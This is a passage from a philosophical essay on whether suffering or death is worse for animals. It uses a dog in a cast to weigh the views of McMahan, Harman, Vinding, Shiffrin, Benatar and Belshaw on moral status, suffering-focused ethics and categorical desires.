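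Both arguments change the numbers in the calculation but not the method. If the dog's ignorance makes each day in the cast worse, the score should be lower than −4. If a person dreads an operation for a week, her suffering lasts a week longer. For the dog, the correction would have to be very large to change the result. Even at −10 a day, the month in the cast would come to −300, compared with +1,825 for the five years afterwards.

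### Whether it matters who suffers

Suppose a dog and a person suffer equally, even with dread and everything else taken into account. In his essay *Animals*, McMahan (2003) wrote that suffering of the same intensity and duration is equally bad, or almost equally bad, wherever it occurs. In 2021 he asked whether the sufferer's moral status could nevertheless affect how strong a reason others have to prevent it.

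He first sets aside the ways the same pain can do more harm to a person. It can keep her from activities that make her life good or damage the rest of her life, as childhood abuse sometimes does. Her understanding of it can also make it worse. But these facts concern what surrounds the pain and don't show that the pain itself matters more because a person feels it. DeGrazia and the philosopher Peter Singer, who says that "pain is pain", doubt that intelligence or other such traits can make any further difference.

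To test this view, McMahan imagines a being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or fears to connect one moment with the next. He calls it an unconnected individual and thinks some very simple animals may be unconnected individuals. He accepts that its pain is bad and that there is a reason to stop the pain for its own sake, but he finds it hard to believe that this reason is as strong as it would be for equal pain in a person. He thinks a person matters in herself, while an unconnected individual is little more than the place where some experiences happen.

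One way to express this in numbers is to treat moral status as a multiplier. In McMahan's example, an unconnected individual's suffering is −100 and a person's is −90. If the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help her, her suffering counts as −180, and a stranger who can help only one of them should help her. McMahan suspects it is more accurate to add a separate reason based on status, which would grow stronger as the suffering got worse. Adding this reason could also favor the person.

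The philosopher Shelly Kagan also uses a multiplier, but he sets it at 1 for persons and at a fraction for animals. If an animal has half the status of a person, suffering of −10 makes the outcome worse by only 5. McMahan prefers to make 1 the lowest multiplier, so that nobody's suffering counts for less than how bad it is for them. McMahan notes that Kagan could rescale his numbers to do the same.

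McMahan is less sure what to say about dogs, cows and pigs, which are not unconnected individuals. He recalls having kidney stones, which caused pain so extreme that he could not think, and he supposes that a dog could have almost the same experience. If a stranger could relieve only one of them and a coin toss favored the dog, McMahan could complain that the stranger should have favored a fellow person, or that he was missing more because of the pain than the dog was. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

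McMahan's view about killing is firmer. He imagines a 20-year-old who will die without an organ transplant. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig with ten years left to live, or from a man who has only days to live and refuses to donate it. The pig would lose more good life than the man, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and that the man's higher moral status best explains why.

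McMahan finds appealing the view that status affects how wrong it is to kill a being but not how wrong it is to hurt it, partly because people's beliefs about killing are unusual. Most people think that murdering a 50-year-old is as wrong as murdering a 30-year-old, although the younger victim usually loses far more. But they think causing someone intense pain for twenty hours is much worse than causing it for ten seconds.

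He still doubts this conclusion, because it would be strange if a being's status gave others an extra reason not to deprive it of good things but no extra reason not to inflict something bad on it. He therefore leans toward thinking that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering, though not much less, and he admits that he is uncomfortable with this position.

The weakest point in the argument is the imaginary being. It is hard to picture agony without any memory or fear, and people who try may be picturing something milder than agony. The argument also implies that if moral status depends on mental abilities, a newborn's pain should matter less than an adult's equal pain, which many people would find hard to accept. McMahan acknowledges that such differences in status conflict with the ideal of human equality, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

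The dispute matters most when someone has to choose between helping a dog and helping a person, and less when all the suffering and happiness at stake belong to one animal. If the dog's status changed the weight of its pain and its pleasure by the same factor, the cast would still be the better choice.

### Bad in itself and bad by comparison

The month in the cast is worth −120 whatever happens next. If a car killed the dog the day after the cast came off, the month would have been just as bad, although it would have been for nothing. On the deprivation account, a painless death deprives a healthy dog of 1,825 points if it would have had five more good years, and of nothing if it would have died that afternoon anyway. An owner can see signs that her dog is suffering now, but to know what it would lose by dying, she has to predict how its life would go if it lived.

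This difference can make suffering seem more urgent than death. McMahan observes that people tend to think it worse to make someone suffer than to deprive them of an equal amount of happiness. But something that is bad only by comparison can still be very bad. A child who never learns to read may not suffer from missing out on books, yet most parents would put her through some tedious lessons so that she can read.

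## Whether pain weighs more than lost happiness

The child's reading lessons are worth some tedium because she has so much to gain from them. Humane omnivores weigh an animal's suffering and happiness differently. They object to making a cow suffer for beef, but not to killing it painlessly, even when it could have lived happily for decades.

### Twenty meals

McMahan argues that this position leads to Suffering Is Worse, the assumption that causing an animal a little suffering is worse than painlessly depriving it of many good years. In his example, one animal provides meat for twenty people to have one meal each. Each person gets ten more units of pleasure from it than from an equally nutritious plant-based meal at the same price. A humane omnivore thinks the 200 extra units of pleasure are enough to justify killing the animal.

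McMahan then asks how much suffering someone could permissibly cause one person in order to give twenty others ten units of pleasure each. His answer is a tiny amount at most. He also supposes, for illustration, that an animal's suffering matters a tenth as much as equal suffering in a person. Someone could then cause the animal ten times that tiny amount, still only a small amount. The same pleasure would therefore justify taking many good years from the animal, but not making it suffer more than a little. If so, causing it more than a little suffering must be worse than taking those years.

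Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit for a person is 2 points of suffering. The limit for the animal is then 20 points, the amount the dog suffers in five days in its cast. If the animal has as much happiness to lose as the dog, a humane omnivore has to believe that 21 points of suffering are worse for the animal than losing 1,825 points of happiness, or at least that they matter more.

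The exact fraction makes little difference. If the animal's suffering mattered only a hundredth as much as a person's, the limit would be 200, still far below 1,825. A humane omnivore could avoid the conclusion by counting it only a thousandth as much, which would raise the limit to 2,000. But then it would be hard to explain why animal suffering is such a serious objection to factory farms.

The limit on suffering comes from the conviction that it is wrong to make one person suffer just so that others can enjoy themselves. Adding up pleasure and pain wouldn't produce this limit, since 200 units of pleasure would outweigh 199 units of pain. A humane omnivore extends some of this protection to animals, but only against pain.

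Some defenders of humane omnivorism seem to think that painlessly killing an animal needs no justification. McMahan replies that this could be true only if the happiness of animals didn't matter. Small children have much the same simple pleasures as animals, like food, games and warm sunshine, and few people think that a toddler's happiness matters only if it helps her enjoy something more refined later. This is a reason not to dismiss animals' pleasures as too crude to count.

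McMahan finds it arbitrary to say that, because animals have a lower moral status, their suffering matters but their happiness doesn't. This view would also count against letting any animal live, since every animal is at risk of suffering and no amount of happiness could offset that risk. Even after the dog's cast came off, its owner would have no reason to keep it alive for its own sake.

### Harman's argument against the Surprising Claim

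Suffering Is Worse compares two harms, while the Surprising Claim is about which acts need a justification. Under the Surprising Claim, causing an animal intense pain is wrong unless something else justifies it, but killing an animal is not wrong in this way, so a farmer who kills a cow painlessly doesn't need a special reason. A person could accept Suffering Is Worse and still reject the Surprising Claim by holding that killing animals is seriously wrong but hurting them is even worse.

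Harman argues that anyone who accepts the first part of the Surprising Claim should reject the second:

1. If we have strong reasons not to cause animals intense pain, this is partly because animals have moral status.
2. If we have such reasons, this is also partly because it is wrong to significantly harm anything with moral status unless something else justifies it.
3. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in the prime of life significantly harms it.
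4. So if we have strong reasons not to cause animals intense pain, painlessly killing a healthy animal in its prime is wrong unless something else justifies it.
5. So the Surprising Claim is false.

Harman starts from something that most meat eaters already believe and asks what explains it. Harman's explanation is about harm in general, so it also covers other significant harms to animals. A critic could reply that the reason not to hurt a dog is simply that pain is bad, not a wider principle about harm. But if someone broke the dog's leg under anesthetic and left it with a painless limp for life, most people would think that this also needed a justification, which is hard to explain if pain is all that matters.

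Harman considers four views that could rescue the Surprising Claim:

- Killing an animal withholds a benefit from it but doesn't harm it.
- Death isn't bad for animals, because they have no desires or plans for the future.
- Moral status belongs to the brief stages that make up an animal's life, and not to the animal itself. Harman objects that this would make it wrong to operate on the young cat.
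- Death harms an animal only slightly, because the animal has weak psychological connections to its future. This is McMahan's view, and Harman tests it on a sick horse called Tommy.

### Whether killing only withholds a benefit

Someone who thinks killing only withholds a benefit can accept the deprivation account and agree that death is bad for a cow. But she thinks something harms a being only if it is bad in itself or leads to something that is, and that a painless death meets neither condition. So she sees killing the cow as like tearing up the $200 check.

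Harman agrees that tearing up the check needs no justification. If every lost benefit counted as a harm, her second premise would require people to justify every change of mind about a gift, and so it would be false. She therefore needs a sense of "harm" that covers killing but not tearing up the check.

Harman's first example is someone who makes another person permanently deaf. The victim loses only the benefit of hearing, yet the attacker has clearly harmed her. Her second example is theft, which deprives the victim only of the benefits the money would have brought. Harman concludes that actively and physically interfering with a person, and so depriving her of a benefit, typically harms her. The same should be true of animals, and killing is an active, physical interference.

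Theft is the weaker example. Harman acknowledges that a thief may violate his victim's rights without harming her, but replies that theft would still need a justification, although it only takes benefits away, and that the same is true of killing. However, the stolen money belonged to the victim, while the acquaintance never owned the $200. A defender of humane omnivorism could say that a cow has no more claim to its future than the acquaintance has to the check.

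Suppose an owner is tired of her puppy barking at the doorbell and has a vet painlessly destroy its hearing. The puppy soon gets used to silence. Most people would still think she needed a much better reason, whether or not they believe puppies have rights. Killing the puppy would end its hearing along with its sight, smell and everything else, so it should require at least as good a reason.

The remaining difference is that the deaf puppy still exists to be worse off, whereas a dead one doesn't. This is the Epicurean objection again, and a humane omnivore who relies on it can no longer say that death is bad for the cow.

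Harman's reply applies only to killing. A vet who fails to treat a stray dog doesn't interfere with it, so the argument doesn't imply that she harms it. Harman believes that people have stronger reasons not to cause harm than to provide benefits, and denies only that killing counts as withholding benefits.

### Giving suffering more weight

Even if killing an animal harms it, its suffering could matter more than an equal amount of lost happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that preventing suffering is morally more important than promoting happiness. His view is suffering-focused, which Knutsson and Vinding define in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024) as giving "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering". They add that such views are usually concerned mainly with severe suffering, not discomfort.

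People can mean two things when they say that suffering matters more than happiness. They may mean that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest happiness, a point that Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, attributes to Adam Smith. If so, terrible days should have very low scores, but one can still add the scores in the usual way. Or they may mean that suffering counts for more than happiness even when the two are equally intense. In that case, one has to multiply the scores for suffering by a number greater than one before adding.

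For the dog, the calculation becomes:

Value of treatment = 1,825 − (120 × weight of suffering)

If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, treatment is still worth 1,585 points. If it counts more than about 15.2 times as much (1,825 ÷ 120), treatment is no longer worthwhile, and the vet should put the dog down. For an older dog with only one good year left, the turning point would be a little over three times.

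The calculation treats the dog's ordinary days as pure happiness, although each +1 is more likely a balance of good and bad. Suppose an ordinary day contains 1.5 points of happiness and half a point of suffering, perhaps while the owner is out or there is thunder. Without weighting, the total does not change. But if suffering counts three times as much as happiness, an ordinary day adds up to zero, and the five years no longer make up for the month in the cast. The turning point for the weight falls from about 15 to between 2 and 3.

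How far it falls depends on what counts as suffering. Vinding, following Mayerfeld, uses the word only for moments that feel bad overall. On this definition, a dog happily chasing a ball despite a slightly sore paw isn't suffering, but its fear during a thunderstorm would still count.

Vinding argues for giving suffering extra weight with an example of two people, Alice and Bob, who both feel neutral. Bob could have an hour of the greatest possible happiness, but only if Alice spent an hour in suffering slightly less intense than his happiness. If happiness and suffering mattered equally, we would have a duty to make Alice suffer, and Vinding thinks most people would deny that we have such a duty.

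Most people probably would. But Alice suffers for Bob's happiness, and someone could object to that without giving suffering extra weight. Alice might willingly go through a bad hour for a slightly better one of her own. The dog's case is like this, since the same dog spends a month in the cast and enjoys the next five years.

In another comparison, Vinding likens suffering to being 50 meters under water and happiness to being 50 meters above it. The two are opposites in one sense, but getting one's head above the surface matters far more than rising any higher. This illustrates how opposites can differ in importance, though it doesn't prove that happiness and suffering do. Vinding also cites a Future of Life Institute survey with more than 14,000 respondents, in which "minimizing suffering" was the most popular goal for a future civilization, ahead of "maximizing positive experiences". He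 acknowledges that some respondents may have chosen it because they think suffering can be more intense than happiness, or is easier to cause.

Critics of giving suffering more weight than happiness suggest that evolution has made people overestimate the importance of suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, even if the best possible pleasure were as intense as the worst possible suffering, it wouldn't follow that they mattered equally. Those who believe in equal weights would still have to justify that view. Anyone who prefers another ratio would have to justify it too, and it is difficult to see how one could establish that suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness and not 20.

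### Pure benefits and the rescue objection

Seana Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, also argues that preventing and relieving harm matters more than providing benefits of a similar size, and often more than providing larger ones. She is especially interested in what people may do to someone who hasn't consented. A surgeon may usually cause an unconscious patient a smaller harm to prevent a greater one. Shiffrin thinks it would be wrong to harm the patient just to give her a pure benefit, unless there is evidence that she would want it. A pure benefit is a good that doesn't consist in removing or preventing something bad.

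Suppose a painful operation would give an unconscious patient an exceptional memory. Many people would think the surgeon should wait until she wakes up and ask her, even if the memory would benefit her more than the pain would harm her. Shiffrin adds that a patient given such a benefit without her consent could be glad to have it and still reasonably demand compensation for the harm.

This could explain Suffering Is Worse. A painless death takes away good experiences but involves nothing bad in itself. Dogs can't consent, so if pure benefits can never make up for harm to someone who hasn't agreed to it, the dog's five good years can't justify its month in the cast.

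McMahan objects that this conflicts with the common belief that doctors may hurt a patient who can't consent in order to save her life. Suppose a doctor has to break an unconscious woman's ribs to restart her heart. If she dies, she won't suffer, so all she gains from weeks of pain is the benefits of living on. McMahan concludes that pure benefits can justify causing pain without consent.

He goes further and argues that if the doctor may cause pain so that the woman continues to have benefits at all, the doctor should also be allowed to cause pain so that she has more of them. He suspects people hesitate over such cases because benefits are hard to predict. One person might love having a brilliant memory and another find it a burden, whereas it is often obvious that one pain is worse than another.

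Someone who shares Shiffrin's view can reply that saving a life prevents a harm, because death is a harm and not just a lack of benefits. Shiffrin holds that killing an innocent person harms her even if someone else would otherwise have killed her immediately, in which case she loses almost no future benefits. Shiffrin also points out that a patient whose rescue required a smaller harm can't reasonably demand compensation for it. This suggests that saving a life differs from giving someone a better memory.

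But the reply doesn't help a humane omnivore. If death is a greater harm to the woman than broken ribs, it seems likely to be a greater harm to a cow than a small amount of suffering. Shiffrin connects the importance of harm with autonomy, so someone might argue that death harms people by ending their control over their lives, and that cows have no control to lose. But newborns don't have it either, and most people think doctors may perform painful surgery to save a newborn's life.

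Another reply is to weaken the principle. Shiffrin mentions a version that allows someone to cause harm for the sake of a benefit only if the justification is unusually strong, for example because the benefit is especially large. A long life easily meets this condition. If the woman's pain came to −120, like the dog's, and she had 40 more years at +1 a day, saving her would be worthwhile even if suffering counted 121 times as much as happiness. McMahan's objection therefore defeats the view that pure benefits never make up for suffering, but it doesn't show that happiness and suffering have equal weight.

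McMahan distinguishes two roles that happiness can play. It has offsetting weight if it can make up for suffering, and reason-giving weight if it provides a reason to create a life or to continue one. He applies this distinction mainly to creating new beings and to simple animals that live entirely in the present. If the dog's future happiness had only offsetting weight, the vet would be allowed to set its leg but would have no reason to do so for the dog's sake. The same view would allow the doctor to leave the unconscious woman untreated, which few people would accept.

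### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, the philosopher David Benatar compares existing with never having existed. He thinks that pain is bad and pleasure is good. He also thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless it deprives somebody. Here "good" means better than the presence of pain, and "not bad" means no worse than the presence of pleasure. It follows that never existing has an advantage over existing, but existing has none over never existing. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however happy the life.

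Few people accept this conclusion, since it implies that a single headache would make a long and blissful life a harm to the person living it. Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains four common beliefs. Most people think there is a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It seems odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one because it would suffer. People can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, but can't regret never having had a happy child for that child's sake. People are sad about strangers who suffer far away, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

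Thaddeus Metz offers a simpler explanation for the beliefs about duty. He thinks people may create a life if, and only if, it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this only restates those beliefs and doesn't explain why nobody mourns for the happy people missing from the island.

Even if Benatar's asymmetry is correct, it doesn't imply that suffering is worse than death. The absence of pleasure is bad when it deprives somebody, and the dog already exists, so putting it down would deprive it of five years of pleasure. The argument therefore counts against breeding cows, but it doesn't make killing them any easier to justify.

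This answer depends on the deprivation account, or something like it. If Epicurus was right that the dead can't be deprived of anything, the dog's month of pain is bad but its loss of future pleasures isn't, so the asymmetry favors putting it down. Benatar also believes that the quality of human life is "actually quite awful". If most lives are more bad than good, even the deprivation account implies that most deaths are good for those who die.

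### Suffering that nothing makes up for

Some philosophers think some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness could make up for it. Giving suffering more weight than happiness doesn't capture this view, however large the weight. Mayerfeld, for example, argues that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being to suffer lifelong torture. Vinding gives overriding importance to preventing extreme suffering. He points out that some beings are in such agony that they consider ending it more important than anything else, and he thinks others should accept their judgment.

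An obvious objection is that people may judge an experience badly while they are absorbed in it. Someone eating potato chips may briefly care more about the next chip than about her health. Vinding replies that people often crave chips without enjoying them much, whereas intense suffering always feels intensely bad. He also thinks that people who aren't suffering can't fully imagine or remember what it is like. That is a reason for caution, but many people who have survived terrible pain are glad to be alive, and it isn't obvious that they know less about the value of their lives than they did when they could think only about the pain.

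On this view, the vet may still put the dog in a cast, because a month of discomfort isn't extreme suffering. But in the next five years, the dog might burn itself badly or develop an agonizing illness. If preventing such suffering matters more than any amount of happiness, even a small risk of it outweighs the dog's 1,825 good days, and it would be better for the dog to die painlessly while it is healthy.

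Vinding accepts a similar conclusion about people. He says the risk of extreme suffering makes it bad for a person to go on living, considered only from her own point of view. He doesn't find this absurd, given how terrible such suffering is. He adds that it makes little practical difference, because early deaths tend to devastate families and people who stay alive can usually prevent much more suffering than they undergo. But these reasons concern effects on others rather than what a dog would lose by dying. They are also weak if the dog's owner would get over her grief quickly, since a dog can't do much to prevent suffering in others.

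Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, takes the more extreme view that positive well-being doesn't exist. He says he has never noticed having an experience that was better than neutral, even at what people usually consider the high points of life. If he called a visit to a spa pleasant, he would mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. On this view, the dog's good days are worth 0 at best, so treatment comes to −120 and a painless death is better for the dog.

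Knutsson thinks people who disagree with him may just be describing the same experiences differently, and he is unsure what more he could say to persuade them. To most people, a dog racing across a beach seems to be doing more than avoiding discomfort.

### Ending all life

The most common objection to giving suffering absolute priority is that it would favor killing everyone. Knutsson discusses the objection as it applies to negative utilitarianism, the theory that the only moral duty is to minimize suffering. He traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against a view of his own, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. Painlessly killing every sentient being on Earth would end all future suffering here, so negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right. This would be true even in a paradise where the only remaining suffering was mild and brief.

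More moderate views don't have this last implication. If suffering counts 15 times as much as happiness, a world with 100 times as much happiness as suffering is still worth keeping, but one with only ten times as much isn't, even if almost everyone in it is glad to be alive.

Vinding accepts that it would be right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life if extreme suffering would otherwise continue, though it might be better to press one that removed only the suffering. He asks whether people who find this absurd would press a button to create a world with such agony. Someone could refuse to create that world and also refuse to destroy it, because destroying it would mean killing beings who want to live. Vinding recognizes that the two acts aren't equivalent, but thinks that anyone who hesitates to create such a world should be less sure that destroying it is absurd.

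He also argues that, in practice, nobody should try to end all life, because an attempt would probably fail and leave a more violent, less cooperative world with more suffering. The warning is sensible, but the objection concerns what would be right if the attempt were certain to succeed.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has implications at least as bad. It implies that killing everyone in a paradise free of suffering would be right if slightly happier beings replaced them. He finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because people most readily approve of killing when it prevents something terrible, as when a vet ends an injured animal's pain.

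Knutsson also thinks that destroying the world would be a smaller loss than people imagine. He cites an agricultural economist, F. Bailey Norwood, and an animal welfare expert, Sara Shields, who each rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Norwood gave pigs −2 and cattle raised for meat 6, while Shields gave them −5 and 2. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood's score was 3 and Shields's was −8, which shows how uncertain such ratings are. The comparison with traditional utilitarianism can't reassure someone who rejects both theories because she thinks killing is wrong in itself.

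In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the objection by basing negative utilitarianism on unmet needs instead of pleasure and pain. Others keep the priority for suffering but add separate moral rules. As Vinding explains, Mayerfeld is sure it would be wrong to seek the painless destruction of sentient life, because he also believes in respect for autonomy and the value of persons. He thinks it might have been better if the world had never existed, but that no one now has the right to destroy it. Clark Wolf similarly thinks the duty not to kill other people can override the duty to relieve suffering.

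This is the most convincing reply, but rules about autonomy and killing people don't obviously protect animals. On an island with only dogs on it, it could still be right to kill them all painlessly to spare them future suffering. Someone who finds this unacceptable can extend the rule against killing to animals. But then the rule would also protect a contented cow from a farmer who wants to sell its meat, and a humane omnivore could no longer defend the farmer by saying that suffering matters more than happiness.

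## Whether death harms a being with no desires about its future

A humane omnivore could still defend the farmer by arguing that pain is bad for any sentient being, but death may harm only those who want something from their future. A woman who hopes to finish her novel and see her daughter grow up will do neither if she dies at 30. If a cow has no such hopes, a painless death takes away nothing it wanted.

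Harman sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Death is bad for a person only because it frustrates her desires and plans for the future.
2. So death is bad for any being only because it frustrates desires and plans.
3. Animals have no desires or plans for the future.
4. So death is not bad for animals.

If this argument is sound, the dog with the broken leg doesn't lose 1,825 points when the vet puts it down, because it has no wishes about the next five years. Several philosophers have defended versions of the argument, but they disagree about what a being must want or understand for death to harm it.

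### Desires that give a reason to live

The best-known version starts from the distinction between categorical and conditional desires in Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". A categorical desire doesn't depend on one's being alive, so it can give a reason to go on living. A novelist who longs to finish her book has a reason to stay alive until it is done. A conditional desire is a desire for something only if one is going to be alive anyway. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to try to reach ninety.

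In *What is the Point of Wild Animals?*, Christopher Belshaw applies this idea to animals. He argues that the deprivation account needs amending because it implies that the worst death is that of a healthy fetus, which has decades of life ahead of it. He thinks death is bad for a being, in a way that matters, only if it loses a good future that it wants.

Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, explains that for Belshaw, death harms a being only if it recognizes something it wants as a reason to stay alive. This requires self-awareness, the ability to reason and some idea of its own mortality, so only persons can meet the condition. That excludes most animals, along with fetuses, young children and people with certain kinds of brain damage.

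Some animals seem to prepare for the future, as when birds set out for Africa or squirrels hide nuts for the winter. Belshaw replies that trees drop their leaves in winter and grow roots toward water, but nobody concludes that a tree wants to survive. In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, he allows that an animal's painless death may be bad in the way a tree's death is, "but not in a way that matters". However, unlike a tree, a dog that dies young may miss years of pleasure.

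Belshaw also doubts that an animal's later pleasures can make up for its pains. A person can accept a painful operation for the sake of a better life afterwards. He thinks a fox that gnaws off its leg to escape a trap acts from present pain and fear, not from a judgment that freedom will be worth it. He concludes that a painless death is better for an animal with significant pain ahead of it, even if its pleasures would outweigh its pains, and so would be better for the dog than being put in a cast.

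### Understanding death, looking ahead and having projects

Ruth Cigman argued in 1981 that only a being that understands death can have categorical desires, as Bradley explains in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* The being must grasp that death would permanently end its future and that the world would go on without it. Someone who believes in immortality still qualifies if she has grasped this idea and rejected it. Cigman's condition excludes babies, toddlers and nearly all animals, although she accepted that people have a duty not to inflict needless suffering on animals.

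Singer argues that preference utilitarians, who judge acts by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences, should count death as harmful to the extent that it frustrates preferences about the future. A being that can't understand that it exists over time has no such preferences. According to *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Singer thinks many animals may have some preferences about the future, but probably fewer and weaker ones than people have, in which case death would harm them less on his view.

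Martha Nussbaum argues that death is harmful when it interrupts a project, something a being has been working on over time, so that its efforts come to nothing. A bird that dies with its nest half built might be an example. Nussbaum proposes that all mammals and birds can have projects but that fish probably can't, which implies that death can harm a cow but probably not a trout.

In *The Cost of Dying*, Demirli (2025) discusses a difficulty for this idea as it applies to people. If someone else finishes a dead woman's work, the interruption may seem to do no lasting damage. Demirli answers that some projects matter to a person because she wants to carry them out herself. A woman who hoped to learn the cello doesn't get what she wanted if her sister learns it after she dies.

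On Demirli's account, death harms a person by depriving her of future goods and by interrupting her projects. If this account also applied to animals, death could harm a trout that has no projects but would have enjoyed more of its life.

### The cow on its way to the grass

Bradley imagines a cow that sees some grass and is walking toward it when a cannonball kills it instantly. He finds it implausible that the cow wanted the grass only on the condition that it would be alive. Conditional desires seem to require more thought than unconditional, or categorical, ones, so people who doubt that cows have sophisticated minds should expect cows' desires to be categorical.

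The cow is already hungry and wants this particular grass, so it isn't acting only on a general desire to eat when hungry, as one might object. Gorman points out that such a general desire gives nobody a reason to live, since it matters only if one is alive to feel hungry. A better objection is that people who wonder whether to go on living don't usually count a meal as a reason. Williams was interested in desires that could settle that question, which a cow presumably never considers.

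Bradley and Belshaw therefore mean different things by a categorical desire. According to Fuller, Bradley treats a desire as categorical unless its owner puts a condition on it, while Belshaw treats it as conditional unless its owner sees it as a reason to live. But Bradley has another argument that works on either definition.

Defenders of the categorical desire view think that death does not harm a being that has only conditional desires, because death cancels those desires rather than frustrating them. For example, a man might want to take a nap this afternoon if he is sleepy. If he is sleepy but a neighbor's drill keeps him awake, the noise frustrates his desire. If he isn't sleepy, his desire is canceled, which seems neither good nor bad for him.

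Suppose, using invented numbers, that eating the grass would be worth +3 to the cow, a frustrated desire is worth −3, and a canceled desire is worth 0. If the cow's desire is categorical, the cannonball leaves the cow 6 points worse off than eating the grass would have. If the desire is conditional, the cow gets 0 instead of +3, which is still 3 points worse. Canceling a desire can therefore be bad for a being that would otherwise have satisfied it.

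The categorical desire view is more attractive in the case of a bedridden woman who is tired of living but wants painkillers for as long as she is alive. If she dies, never getting them seems no loss to her. Bradley's explanation is that she wants the painkillers only to end her pain, which death also does. The cow, however, wants to eat the grass, or to have the sensations of eating it, for its own sake, and death doesn't provide that. Bradley adds that death could be bad even for the woman if, after a few more days, she would have begun to want other things and got them.

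### People who want nothing from their future

Harman describes a person so depressed that she wants to die and has no desires or plans for the future. Her family is about to get her treatment, and if she lives she will recover and have a good life. If she dies today, her death frustrates no plans, but it is hard to believe that she loses nothing.

Belshaw once said he was unsure whether death is bad for someone in a similar position. Fuller reports that he later argued that depressed people do have categorical desires, which are latent but can be recovered. This is somewhat plausible, since a sleeping novelist still wants to finish her book. But Fuller objects that a depressed person firmly rejects her desire to live, rather than merely failing to think about it. It is also unclear how long someone would have to be depressed before she no longer had the latent desire.

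In Harman's other example, a woman enjoys life but lives entirely in the moment, with no expectations, plans or desires about the future, not even hidden ones. If she dies, she misses years that she would have enjoyed. Harman admits that the case is farfetched, and readers may find it hard to imagine the woman without a few hopes. But Belshaw can't easily object that nobody could live like that, because he thinks most animals live in much the same way.

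Counting only the desires a being has now also leads to strange results for animals. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, a chapter of Peter Carruthers's book *The Animals Issue*, points out that a preference utilitarian would have to feed a hungry dog unless doing something else would be better. Yet killing the dog while it was hungry would be worse than killing it after it had eaten and fallen asleep, because the sleeping dog would have no active desires to frustrate.

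A preference utilitarian can avoid this result by counting the desires that the dog would have had later. The dog would have satisfied many of them, so death deprives it of those satisfactions even if it is not looking forward to them now.

### Infants

A newborn meets neither Belshaw's condition nor Cigman's, but most people think a healthy baby's death is a terrible loss for the baby as well as its parents. Bradley objects to Cigman that something can be bad for a being that doesn't understand why. Lead paint, for instance, can harm a toddler who has never heard of lead.

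Cigman's condition is also strange because it can depend on a false belief. If there is no afterlife, a woman who believes in one is wrong. Yet because she has considered the idea that death is the end and rejected it, death can be bad for her under Cigman's condition, though not for a baby who has never thought about death.

Belshaw accepts that death isn't bad for babies, though Fuller notes that Belshaw says in passing that it can be bad for three-year-olds. Belshaw can add that other people usually have strong reasons to keep a baby alive, since its parents love it and would grieve. But most people think that doctors should also save an abandoned baby whom nobody would miss, and should do so for the baby's sake.

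One might try to include babies by counting what they would want if they were informed and rational. Faria (2022), in *Moral Considerability*, describes theories of well-being that count such hypothetical desires and notes that these theories would apply to animals too. A cow that knew it had a good future would presumably want that future. Fuller adds that requiring this desire hardly changes the deprivation account, because an informed and rational being would want any future that was good for it. Belshaw, however, counts only actual desires.

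In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) also objects that if death can be bad only for a being that wants to live, it should be good only for a being that wants not to live. A baby that faces only agony can't want not to live, so on this view death couldn't be good for the baby either. *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* similarly objects that such views can't explain why it is sometimes good to prevent people from continuing to exist.

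McMahan recognizes that Belshaw could reply that suffering is bad for a baby whether or not the baby wanted beforehand to avoid it, so there is always a reason to prevent it. But McMahan thinks the same reasoning applies to pleasure, which is good for a baby when it comes, even if the baby never looked forward to it. He finds no argument in Belshaw's article for treating the two so differently.

McMahan also imagines that someone could ensure, without burdening anyone, that a baby will have more good things in its life at age 30 if it lives that long. The baby can't want this now, but there still seems to be a reason to do it. McMahan argues that if there is a reason to give the baby more good things in the future rather than fewer, there should also be a reason to save its life so that it has some rather than none.

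In *Lives*, Belshaw accepts that people have reason to increase animals' pleasures for the animals' own sakes. He could say that this reason applies only while an animal is alive and doesn't require anyone to keep it alive. But that makes his view of the dog hard to defend. He counts the month in the cast against treatment even if the dog never thought about it beforehand, but gives no weight to the next five years because the dog never looked forward to them.

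### What animals remember and expect

Even if death harms only those with desires about the future, it might harm many animals. Much of the disagreement is about mental time travel, the ability to recall one's past experiences and imagine possible future ones. Psychologists call this kind of recall episodic memory. It includes remembering a morning spent in the vet's waiting room, but not simply knowing that the vet's office is on Main Street.

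Some of the best-known evidence comes from scrub jays, birds that hide food and retrieve it later. Fuller describes research by Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and Nathan Emery, including a 1998 study by Clayton and Dickinson. When the jays returned to their stores, they prioritized the food that would spoil sooner, which suggests they had kept track of what they had hidden, where and when. Jays that knew other birds were watching also pretended to hide food in several places before settling on one.

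Scientists call this kind of memory "episodic-like". The jays' choices show what they remembered, but not whether they relived the moment of hiding the food. A jay might have learned to avoid food buried too long ago without recalling the morning it buried a particular item. It might also hide food without imagining itself eating it later. The jays still seem more flexible than Belshaw's trees, since they take account of what food they have hidden and who is watching. Fuller sees their behavior as a sign of some concern for their future.

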